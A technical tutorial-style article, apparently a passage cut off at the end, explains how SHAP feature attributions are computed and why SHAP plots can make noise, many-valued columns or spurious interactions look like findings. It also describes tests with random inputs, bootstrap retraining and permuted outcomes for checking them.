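# Sanity-checking SHAP explanations with random data and repeated model runs

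## What a SHAP plot shows and where its variation comes from

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features, the columns of data the model uses. If a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and dozens of blood tests, SHAP calculates how far each of these moves that patient's prediction up or down from the model's average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, and the SHAP software library computes and plots the numbers. Most people first see SHAP as a plot that ranks features, and they often read the ranking as a discovery about patients, borrowers or genes. That reading is sometimes right. Knowing what the numbers are helps in judging when, and the quickest way to learn that is to work a few out by hand.

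### Dividing one prediction

The idea comes from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for splitting a sum that several players earn together, when what each one adds depends on who has already joined. Let the players join in every possible order, note what each adds on arrival, and average over the orders. In SHAP the players are the features and the sum is the prediction. Write N for the set of all M features and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the subset S have known values. The Shapley value of feature i is then

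$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction in front is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A SHAP value is the share of one prediction's difference from the average prediction that this formula assigns to one feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division has all three of these properties: the shares add up to that difference, a missing feature's share is zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes the feature contribute more.

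The formula leaves open what v(S), the value function, should be. A trained model needs an entry in every column, so nobody can simply leave a feature out. SHAP instead fills the gap from background data, a set of rows that supply values for the features it treats as absent. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write this as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[f(x_S, Z_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

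Here f is the model, x is the row being explained, and Z is a random background row. The features in S keep their values from x, the rest take their values from Z, and v(S) is the model's average output over the background rows.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used a model small enough for pencil and paper. It is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with two features, fever and cough. The output is a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for anyone else. Take four people as background, one for each combination of symptoms, and the average prediction is 20. Now explain the patient who has both. If fever is known and cough is not, half the background rows supply a cough and half do not, so the expected output is 40. It is also 40 when only the cough is known, and 80 when both are.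 Fever therefore adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, and the same goes for cough:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 30$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 30$$

The two values sum to 60, which is the prediction of 80 minus the average of 20. A second version of the tree adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. This raises the prediction to 90 and the average to 25. The value for fever stays at 30 and the value for cough rises to 35, so the two sum to 65, which again equals the prediction minus the average.

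Those numbers depend on the background. Suppose every background row came from somebody with a cough. The first tree's average prediction would then be 40. Knowing that the patient has a cough would not change it, so cough would get zero and fever would get all of the remaining 40 points. Both calculations are correct for the same tree and patient, but the first compares the patient with a mixed population and the second with other people who cough. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background as part of what SHAP measures rather than as a detail of the arithmetic.

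Filling gaps this way can also produce people who could not exist, such as a very tall adult with the weight of a toddler. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares this "interventional" value function with an "observational" one, which averages only over values that are plausible given the known features. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a US health survey, using age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional SHAP value for BMI was zero, but the observational one was not, because BMI correlates with features that the model does use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey whose main claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, notes that the two versions agree only when features are independent.

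### Exact values for trees, estimates for other models

The number of subsets grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, and each subset needs its own average over the background, so using the formula directly soon becomes impractical. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids enumerating the subsets for models built from decision trees. At a split on a known feature, the row being explained follows its own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it goes down both branches, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way. In the fever tree, this weighting turns 80 and 0 into 40. The algorithm handles all subsets at once by recording, for each leaf, the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach it. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time falls from the order of TL2<sup>M</sup>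 to TLD<sup>2</sup>. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

SHAP's tree explainer can use either rows supplied by the user or the training counts already stored in the tree as its background. For supplied rows, the documentation recommends a random sample of 100 to 1,000. Both options give exact results, but for different value functions.

KernelSHAP works for any model that returns a number. It takes a collection of subsets, fills the absent columns from the background, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear regression in which each feature is a 1 when present and a 0 when absent. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients are Shapley values if a subset of s features gets the weight

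$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, each subset of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25 and each subset of two gets 0.125, so subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full count more in the regression. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the SHAP values to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline.

With more than a dozen or so features, KernelSHAP usually works from a sample of the feature subsets, so its SHAP values are estimates. According to its documentation, it runs 2M + 2,048 model evaluations per prediction by default, where M is the number of features, and more evaluations lower the variance. Since version 0.47, the regression also keeps only ten features by default, so in a table of fifty columns, forty will have a SHAP value of zero in any given row, even if the model uses them. Goldwasser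 and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that because of sampling, rerunning the same procedure on the same model can put different features at the top.

### Reading the plots

Here are the SHAP values in the first fever-and-cough tree for all four people, with the same four as background.

| Person | Prediction | Fever | Cough | Sum of SHAP values |
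|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | 10 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The values in each feature's column average to zero, so that average can't be used to rank the features. SHAP's usual summary, called global importance, is the mean absolute value over many rows. Here it is 20 for both fever and cough.

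A bar plot draws one bar of that length for each feature, with the longest at the top. SHAP's *bar plot* shows at most ten bars by default. The bars have no sign, so a feature that always raises the prediction and one that always lowers it can look the same.

A beeswarm plot shows each row of data as one dot on every feature's horizontal strip. The dot's position gives the SHAP value, and its colour gives the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many rows share a SHAP value. For the toy tree, fever's strip has red dots at 30 and 10 and blue dots at −10 and −30, which shows that fever raises the predicted risk. By default, SHAP's *beeswarm plot* again orders features by global importance, which favours features with a modest effect on everyone over those with a large effect on a few. In the library's example, a model that predicts who earned over $50,000 in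 the 1990s, age ranks first by that measure, but the largest effect on any one person comes from capital gain.

A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the toy tree, the two people with fever have SHAP values of 10 and 30 for that feature because one of them also has a cough. This vertical spread indicates that the model combines features instead of adding up separate effects. (SHAP can also compute interaction values, the parts of a prediction attributed to two features jointly.) For the income model, the vertical axis of SHAP's *scatter plot* (the library's name for a dependence plot) is in log-odds, the default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for tree models. A SHAP value of 0.7 there means that the odds roughly double, not that the probability rises by 70 percentage points.

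### Where randomness enters

Producing a SHAP plot from a table of data involves training a model, computing its SHAP values and drawing them, but the table itself is already a matter of chance. Patients from another year, or another random split into training and test sets, would have given different rows. An analyst who has only one table can imitate a fresh draw with a bootstrap resample, a dataset of the original size drawn from the original rows with replacement. Some rows then appear several times and, in a large table, about 37% do not appear at all.

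Training also adds random variation. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before, and users commonly have it fit each tree to a random part of the table. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) sampled 30% of the rows and 15% of the columns for a kidney disease model. Neural networks start from random weights and usually go through the rows in random order. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so using the same seed repeats a run and changing it gives a new one.

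Changing the random seed can move a lot of credit between features when they are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. Suppose a table records body weight in both kilograms and pounds. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. If one training run puts the whole coefficient on kilograms and the next puts it on pounds, the predictions are identical but all of the credit moves from one column to the other. Real columns are rarely this redundant, though the income data come fairly close, with one column for marital status and another for relationship within the household.

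The explainer then draws background rows and, in KernelSHAP, subsets of features. Hwang and colleagues separate these choices from training by using one seed for the model and another for the background sample. Rerunning the explainer on the same trained model and row shows explainer noise, while retraining with the explainer's settings fixed shows training noise, which arises because each retraining gives a different model. Hwang and colleagues found a lot of both. Their second seed did not reliably control which subsets KernelSHAP drew, so what they report as explainer noise may not come from the background sample alone.

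Lundberg and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as having "zero estimation variability", but this holds only for one trained model and one set of background rows. The values change if an analyst draws new background rows or retrains the model. Rerunning TreeSHAP a hundred times on the same model and background gives the same plot each time, but doesn't show whether training with another seed would have produced it.

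Drawing the plot contributes the least variation. Global importance is an average over the rows the analyst chose to explain, so a different choice of rows can swap two nearly tied features around tenth place in and out of a plot that shows only the top ten. SHAP dependence plots also have an automatic jitter setting, which moves dots slightly sideways so that they don't hide one another but doesn't change the SHAP values.

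### Two questions about one plot

How well a SHAP plot describes the model depends on whether the explainer used enough samples and whether its background data suits the comparison the reader has in mind. The library can check that the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's output, which catches some computation errors. Whether the model describes the data depends on its training and on whether the relations it learned would hold among patients or borrowers outside the training data.

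Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's particular model works, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares about the biology and would accept any model that captured it. They recommend interventional values for the applicant and observational ones for the biologist. In their simulation, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. But this advice concerns how to divide credit among correlated features, and it assumes that the model has learned something. Both value functions average the model's outputs without using the measured outcomes, so SHAP will correctly divide up a model's predictions even if the model has memorised noise. (TreeSHAP can also explain a model's error instead of its prediction, which does use the outcomes.)

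To time TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues generated random datasets, deliberately overfitted XGBoost models of 1,000 trees to them, and explained the models' predictions. TreeSHAP's values for such models are exact, even when the data contain no real patterns, as was the case here.

The toy tree can show the same thing on a small scale. Suppose four people, one for each combination of symptoms, get their risk scores from a lottery with three tickets marked 0 and one marked 80, and the person with fever and cough draws the 80. A tree that grows until everyone has a separate leaf reproduces these scores exactly, and it is the same tree explained above. For the person with both symptoms, SHAP credits 30 points to fever and 30 to cough, which describes the tree accurately but is not evidence about illness. If a second lottery gives the 80 to the person with fever only, the value for cough in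 the person with both symptoms changes from +30 to −30, and the red and blue dots for cough switch sides on the beeswarm plot. The bar plot is the same after both lotteries, with fever and cough each at 20.

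## Why a plot of noise can look like a finding

The lottery tree had a leaf for every person, so it could fit any set of outcomes. Linear regression is far less flexible, but fitting it to noise also produces a SHAP plot that looks like a finding. The formula for its SHAP values is so simple that anyone can predict what the plot will look like before generating any data.

### A regression on pure noise

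Suppose a table has 100 rows and 10 features, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The outcome also has variance 1 and has nothing to do with any of the features, so every true coefficient is zero. The fitted coefficients are not zero, because in 100 rows each feature correlates a little with the outcome by luck. Their standard deviation is about 1/√100, or 0.1. (The exact figure is 0.107, because the regression estimates ten of them at once.)

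As for any linear model, the SHAP value of feature j in row i is the fitted coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean:

$$\phi_{ij} = \hat\beta_j\,(x_{ij} - \bar x_j)$$

A standard normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, from its mean, so each feature's global importance is about 0.8 times the absolute value of its coefficient. Among ten coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest absolute value is typically about 0.19, the second largest 0.14 and the smallest 0.01. The corresponding bars are about 0.15, 0.11 and 0.01 long. The top feature looks fifteen times as important as the bottom one, although the same random process produced both.

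The usual summary statistics may not show that the data are noise either. R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for, averages 10/99, or about 0.10, on the training rows, which would be unremarkable in a study of human behaviour. With ten features, there is also a 40% chance that at least one coefficient is significant at the conventional 5% level.

The beeswarm plot is even more persuasive. Each SHAP value is exactly proportional to the feature's distance from its mean, so the colours on every strip run in perfect order from blue to red, or from red to blue if the coefficient is negative. This clean separation shows only that the model is linear, though it is easy to mistake for a strong and consistent effect. A dependence plot of any of the ten features is a straight line for the same reason.

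More data makes the bars in a plot of noise shorter, but the plot looks the same because the axis scales to fit the longest bar. With 10,000 rows that bar would be about 0.015, which a reader would notice only by checking the numbers.

### Why the plot gives no warning

The SHAP values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The whole difference is divided among the features, with no separate term for chance. In the noise regression, the predictions for the training rows have a standard deviation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10). All of that variation is overfitting, and SHAP divides it among the ten features as it would a real effect. If a model has fitted both signal and noise, each bar can include some of both.

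Flexible models tend to overfit more, so importance measures have more overfitting to divide among the features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, studied an older measure, impurity importance, which credits a feature with the drop in the outcome's variance at each split that uses it. Even when every feature is noise, the importances add up to the whole variance of the outcome if the tree grows until each leaf holds a single outcome value. Similarly, when a model has memorised its training data, the SHAP values for each training row add up to that row's actual outcome minus the average prediction.

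Taking absolute values also hides the noise. Over many repetitions of the experiment, a noise feature's coefficient averages zero, but the length of its bar averages about 0.06. If ten hospitals each ran the regression on their own noise, averaging their coefficients would pull them towards zero. Averaging their bar plots would instead give a plot with ten bars of about 0.06 each, which would look steadier than any of the original plots.

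The plot then sorts the bars, so one feature always comes first. In a new sample of noise, each of the ten features is equally likely to come first.

Readers can often find a plausible explanation for whatever the plot shows. Suppose the top feature is called "coffee" and the outcome is blood pressure. A reader could explain a positive coefficient by noting that caffeine is a stimulant, and a negative one by supposing that the antioxidants help or that people with high blood pressure have been told to cut down. A plausible story is weak evidence when the opposite result would have had one too. Experience may not be much protection, since Kaur and colleagues (2020), cited in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), note that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values.

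### Why trees favour columns with many values

In the regression, every feature was equally likely to look important by chance, but decision trees favor some noise columns over others. A tree can split a yes-or-no column in one place, a column with twenty ordered values in 19, and a continuous measurement on 120 patients in 119. The tree tries every split and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, so the best of 119 splits on a continuous noise column will usually beat the single split on a yes-or-no one.

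*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) tested whether this affects SHAP. Its simulated tables had 120 rows and five features unrelated to a yes-or-no outcome, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. SHAP values from random forests (averages of many trees, each grown on its own bootstrap resample) strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. The bias remained when Loecher made the two-category feature informative, with the outcome occurring 35% of the time in one category and 65% in the other.

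Loecher also trained a forest to predict who survived the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is just a serial number, but every passenger has a different one, and SHAP assigned it some importance. A related measure, which follows each passenger's path down the trees, still assigned the ID sizeable importance after Loecher randomly shuffled its values.

Small leaves make the problem worse, because it is easier to find a lucky split among five rows than among five hundred. For impurity importance, Li and colleagues proved that the expected total credit going to noise features is at most of the order of

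$$\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where d is the depth of the trees, n the number of rows, p the number of features and m the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, but their simulations show SHAP getting worse in the same way. They generated 1,000 rows with 50 features, the first with two distinct values, the second with three, and so on up to 51, and let five of the first ten influence the outcome. They scored each importance measure by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen noise feature, so that 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For a yes-or-no outcome, SHAP scored 0.55 when leaves could hold a single row and 0.68 when they needed at least 100. For a very noisy numerical outcome the scores were 0.33 and 0.46, so noise features outranked the relevant ones more often than not.

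This case was deliberately hard because all the relevant features had few values. SHAP did much better on real genomic measurements, with outcomes simulated from five of them, scoring 0.82 with small leaves and 0.91 with large ones. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that tree-based models other than random forests are also biased toward features with many values.

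Analysts can create many-valued columns without meaning to. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that, in experiments on US census income data, dividing age into more groups raised its SHAP values, and the choice of grouping moved age by as much as 20 places in the ranking. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because finer age groups carry more information about income. A SHAP plot doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that information and how much comes from having more places to split.

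### What held-out rows do and do not cure

One common precaution is to compute SHAP values on held-out rows, which the model did not see in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, set aside rows for this purpose, reasoning that training rows would inflate the credit of features the model had memorised. *OTCliM* (2024), which describes a model of atmospheric turbulence, instead favours training rows. It argues that SHAP explains predictions rather than true values, so it is best to use the rows where the two are closest, usually the training rows. That reasoning is risky, because overfitting also brings predictions closer to the true values on training rows.

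For the noise regression, calculating SHAP values on held-out rows barely changes the plot. The coefficients are the same and the new rows are just as spread out, so the bars are about as long as before and the colours separate just as cleanly. The model's accuracy, however, drops sharply. R-squared on the new rows averages about −0.12, so the model predicts worse than a constant would. The bar plot doesn't show this, because SHAP values are calculated without the new rows' outcomes.

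In forests of deep trees, computing SHAP values on held-out rows reduces the credit that noise columns get. When a training row has a leaf to itself, the tree predicts that row's own outcome, and any noise column used on the path to the leaf gets some of the credit. Other trees trained on the same row tend to push its prediction in the same direction, so the credit adds up across the forest. For a held-out row, the splits on noise columns push the prediction up in some trees and down in others, so their effects partly cancel out.

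They don't cancel completely. Loecher repeated the 50-feature simulation using each tree's out-of-bag rows, the ones its bootstrap resample had left out. SHAP's AUC was 0.56 on the rows each tree had trained on, 0.73 on the out-of-bag rows and 0.66 on both together. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 rows instead of 1,000 in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) and found a smaller gain, from 0.82 for ordinary SHAP to 0.85 for an out-of-bag version. They also tried a correction that Loecher proposed in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023). It shrinks a feature's SHAP values when they disagree with those from a separate sample, and it scored 0.79, slightly worse than no correction. With only five repetitions, though, these differences may not mean much.

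On the Titanic data, using out-of-bag rows did not by itself remove the passenger ID's importance. Multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome (1 or 0) and then averaging without taking absolute values did remove it. With this method, a feature scores well only if it raises predictions for passengers whose outcome was 1.

The noise regression shows why this needs both the outcomes and the held-out rows:

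| Typical result in the noise regression | Training rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| Longest SHAP bar | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R-squared | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Outcome-weighted SHAP values, summed over features | 0.10 | 0 |

On training rows, the weighted values add up to the variance the model appears to explain, so overfitting raises them too. On new rows, each averages zero because the new outcomes are unrelated to the coefficients. SHAP values that explain the model's error also use the outcomes. *LLpowershap* (2024) uses these values to select features, and likewise reports lower values for noise features on unseen rows than on training rows.

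### A watermark that carries no information

An uninformative feature can get credit even without overfitting. In 2019, researchers applied an attribution method, which like SHAP scores each input's contribution to a prediction, to an image classifier and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class of training images than in the other, and the case became a well-known example of a method revealing what a model had learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if it had been uninformative.

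They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They then explained the models' predictions for test images, each with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from how steeply the output changes with each pixel.

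The models had clearly learned different things. Those trained on images where the watermark helped tell cats from dogs had an AUC (here, the chance of scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) of 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained on images with the watermark equally common on both animals had an AUC of about 0.89 on both kinds of image.

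The explanations hardly registered this. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's position by the average over the whole image, so 1 means nothing special. For Gradient SHAP, averaged over cats and dogs, the results were:

| Watermark during training | Test image with watermark | Same image without it |
|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.8 | 1.1 |
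| On 50% of each | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Never | 2.3 | 1.2 |

An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, scored about 1.7 on the watermarked images. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 63% of the variation in the Gradient SHAP scores (45% to 67% across the five methods). Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for 2% (2% to 3% across methods). This second effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but too small to see in a single heat map.

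Part of the explanation is probably the same arithmetic as in the regression, where a feature gets more credit the further it is from its background value. Gradient SHAP's background here was an all-black image, so a watermark's bright pixels were far from it. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had the high values, the models classified just as well, but Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. They used default settings and one type of network and did not try other backgrounds, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other images, let alone to tabular data.

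Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect how visually prominent something is, largely independently of the model. But the attributions may reflect both prominence and the model. The models trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, with AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on the half-and-half images. The watermark was therefore affecting their output, and some of the attribution it received may accurately describe that effect. A model can also make good use of an uninformative feature, for instance by learning what a watermark looks like to subtract it from the animal underneath.

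A feature can score as important without carrying information about the target. The half-and-half watermark was useless for telling cats from dogs, but it scored almost as high as the watermark that predicted the class. A drop in accuracy when the watermark stopped predicting the class revealed which models had relied on it.

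## Testing a trained model on random inputs

Analysts who doubt a pattern in a SHAP plot can run the trained model on random rows and see whether the pattern reappears. The SHAP library's older documentation demonstrates this on simulated data, followed by a second check that involves retraining the model. The suspicious pattern in that example is an interaction between two features, so measuring it requires SHAP interaction values.

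### Interaction values

In the fever-and-cough tree, fever adds 20 points to the predicted risk when it joins first and 40 when it joins after cough. The extra 20 points belong to the two symptoms jointly, but ordinary SHAP values hide this by giving half to each. Lundberg and colleagues separate the joint part. For features i and j, and a subset S of the other features, they calculate how much more i adds when j is present:

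$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The interaction value is a weighted sum of this quantity over all such subsets:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} w(|S|)\,\nabla_{ij}(S), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}$$

Here w(s) is the weight of a subset with s features, and the factor of one half splits the joint effect equally between two cells of a matrix, one in row i and one in row j. The diagonal holds the main effects, which are what remains of each SHAP value after subtracting the interaction values in its row. For the patient with both symptoms, the joint effect is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, which gives this matrix:

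| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 |

Each row adds up to that symptom's SHAP value of 30.

If a model only adds up separate feature effects, its matrix of SHAP interaction values has zeros off the diagonal. SHAP's *Basic SHAP Interaction Value Example in XGBoost* shows this with a small tree that reproduces 2a − 3b exactly, where a and b are each 0.5 or −0.5. Adding 2bc to the outcome, where c is another such feature, puts 0.25 in each of the two off-diagonal cells for b and c when both are 0.5.

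### An interaction the data did not contain

The older notebook, SHAP's *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, generates 10,000 rows with ten independent standard normal features. The outcome is a weighted sum of the ten features, with no noise or interactions. The notebook trains on 5,625 rows, uses 1,875 to decide when to stop adding trees, and keeps 2,500 for the explanations.

The first model's trees have a single split. Each tree can use only one feature, so their sum can't contain an interaction. The second model's trees are up to three splits deep. One of these might split on feature 8 and then on feature 1 in the right-hand branch only, which is an interaction within that tree. Over hundreds of trees, these interactions mostly cancel out, but not completely.

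The bar plots for the two models look similar. But the second model's dependence plot for feature 8, its most important feature, has some vertical spread that corresponds to the values of feature 1. A plot of the interaction values for the two features shows a "seemingly clear pattern", in the notebook's words.

The notebook then replaces the 2,500 test rows with new random ones and gets the same pattern, so the pattern is not an accident of the original test rows. The model itself contains the interaction, even though there was no real interaction to learn.

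This test is fairly easy to pass. Once a model is trained, TreeSHAP's interaction values are a fixed function of the row, so new rows only evaluate the same function at other points. The background doesn't change either, because SHAP's tree explainer uses the training counts stored in the trees when it is given no background data. The pattern could have disappeared only if it came from a few odd rows or from a chance relation among the features in the test set. Even the regression on pure noise would pass, since its dependence plots are straight lines whichever rows are explained.

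For the second check, the notebook draws five bootstrap resamples of the training data, trains a model on each, and plots the same pair of features. The pattern "seems to go away". If the original table contained a substantial interaction between features 8 and 1, most of these models should have shown it again. Its disappearance suggests that the pattern in the first plot came from chance in the rows or in the training rather than from a real interaction in the data.

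### Why random inputs do not give small SHAP values

Random inputs can get SHAP values far from zero even when SHAP is working correctly, because a trained model applies the same function to every input. For example, if a linear model has a coefficient of 2 for a feature with mean zero, an input of 1.5 gets a SHAP value of 3, whether it is a patient's measurement or a random number.

The length of the bars on random inputs therefore depends on how steeply the model responds and how widely the inputs vary. For a linear model, doubling the inputs' spread around the mean doubles the length of every bar. For trees, the bars grow less because the prediction is constant beyond the outermost split. In the notebook, the random rows come from the same distribution as the test rows, so the bars should be about as long for both.

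Small SHAP values on random inputs would show that the model is insensitive to the feature around those inputs, but they would not be evidence that the explanation is sound. Measuring how much importance chance can produce requires introducing randomness before training, for instance by shuffling the labels, so that the model can fit it.

### Weaknesses in the demonstration

The retrained models differ from the original in more than their data:

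| | Model with the interaction | Five retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rows sampled for each tree | 20% | 50% |
| Columns sampled for each tree | 50% | 100% |
| Best round of training | 612 | 532 to 1,310 |

The learning rate scales down each tree's contribution. Each original tree trains on a 20% sample of the rows, or about 1,125 rows, while each retrained tree trains on about 2,800. XGBoost's documentation recommends a row sample of at least 50%. Each original tree also uses only five of the ten columns, so features 8 and 1 can appear together in only 22% of the original trees, whereas they can appear together in any of the retrained ones. The original settings were probably noisier, so the better settings may have removed some of the false interaction. The notebook can't separate this effect from that of resampling.

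The stopping rule is also wrong for this outcome. The notebook stops training when log loss on the validation rows no longer improves. Log loss scores predicted probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes and is never negative, but here it reaches about −49. The outcomes are ordinary numbers, many of them below 0 or above 1, and XGBoost treats any prediction outside that range as a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. The score then depends mainly on whether a prediction falls on the right side of 0 or 1, and hardly at all on how close it is to the actual value.

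The current notebook repeats the single-split model on the same data but uses root mean squared error (RMSE) instead, which gives an idea of how early the old rule stopped training. The old rule stopped that model after about 1,400 trees, but in the new run RMSE is 0.96 after 1,000 trees, 0.60 after 2,000, and still falling at 10,000, where it reaches 0.14. The retrained models may also have stopped too early. Four of the five did less fitting than the original, as measured roughly by the learning rate times the number of trees.

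Finally, the notebook's result rests on comparing plots of one pair of features by eye. SHAP selected that pair because, by default, its dependence plot colours the dots by whichever feature seems to interact most strongly with the one on the axis. Feature 1 was the most striking of nine candidates, so its pattern would tend to look weaker in a new model even if every model contained equally strong false interactions. The retrained models might have had false interactions between other pairs, which the notebook doesn't plot.

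The simulation excludes the interaction by design, so the interaction is not real despite these weaknesses. The weaknesses matter for anyone who applies the procedure to real data, where the answer is unknown.

The current documentation no longer includes the procedure. SHAP's *Release notes* list an update to "modernize" the notebook, and the current *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost* has neither the random inputs nor the bootstrap resamples. It also doesn't set the tree depth for the model it still calls "depth 3". The older version of XGBoost defaulted to 3, but the default is now 6. The text says this model fits the linear function "much better", though its validation error is 0.215, higher than the single-split model's 0.137.

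### A cleaner version

A better test keeps the depth, learning rate and sampling fractions of the original model. It also fixes the number of trees, chosen once by RMSE, so that a retrained model can't miss the interaction by stopping early. Retraining on the same rows with new seeds shows how much of the pattern is training noise. Retraining on bootstrap resamples adds the effect of drawing different rows. If the analyst still needs a validation set, resampling after the split, as the notebook does, keeps copies of the same row from appearing in both the training and validation sets.

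Explanations for every model should use the same rows and the same background. TreeSHAP makes this difficult by default because it uses the training counts stored in each retrained model. The shapiq software library can instead compute interaction values against a fixed reference dataset.

The interaction also needs a number. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measures false interactions by the largest value that a method gives to any pair without a true interaction, in units of the standard deviation of the model's output. Dividing by that standard deviation makes models of different outcomes comparable. Since absolute values don't cancel across models, it is better to average the signed interaction values over the B retrained models first, row by row, and take absolute values afterwards:

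$$A_{jk} = \frac{1}{n\,s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} 2\,\Phi^{(b)}_{jk}(x_i)\right|$$

Here n is the number of rows explained, s is the standard deviation of the original model's output, and multiplying by 2 combines the two halves of the joint effect. If the direction of the interaction varies randomly from model to model, averaging over 50 models shrinks the result to about a seventh of its single-model size, while a repeatable interaction keeps its size.

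An interaction can be repeatable and still be false, because bootstrap resamples all come from one table and share its chance patterns. Friedman and Popescu (2008) explain in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* that correlated features cause a further problem. Suppose the outcome depends on age along a curve, and income is strongly correlated with age. A model can reproduce the curve from age alone or from a combination of age and income, with nearly the same predictions. An accurate model may therefore contain a large interaction that the real relationship lacks, and that interaction may reappear every time the model is retrained.

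Their remedy is to find out how much interaction the whole procedure produces when there is none. They first fit a model that can't contain interactions, such as one built from single-split trees. Call its predictions F<sub>A</sub>. They then create an artificial outcome for each row by adding the prediction error of another, randomly chosen row:

$$\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \big(y_{p(i)} - F_A(x_{p(i)})\big)$$

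where p is a random reordering of the rows. The new table has the same features, with the same correlations, and an outcome with no interactions. The analyst refits the full model with identical settings, measures the interaction, and repeats this many times. A real interaction should exceed nearly all of the values from the artificial tables. If the analyst picked the pair because it looked strongest, the fair comparison is between the largest value among all 45 pairs in the real table and the largest among all 45 in each artificial one.

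This works only if the additive model fits well, because otherwise some of the separate effects end up in the errors and become noise in the artificial tables. The notebook's old single-split model, with an RMSE of at least 0.6 on an outcome with a standard deviation of 2.2, would have been a poor choice.

Friedman and Popescu use a measure of their own, H², which also works for models without a fast SHAP algorithm. It relies on partial dependence, the average prediction when one or two features are set to chosen values and the rest keep the values they have in the data. After centring these functions at zero,

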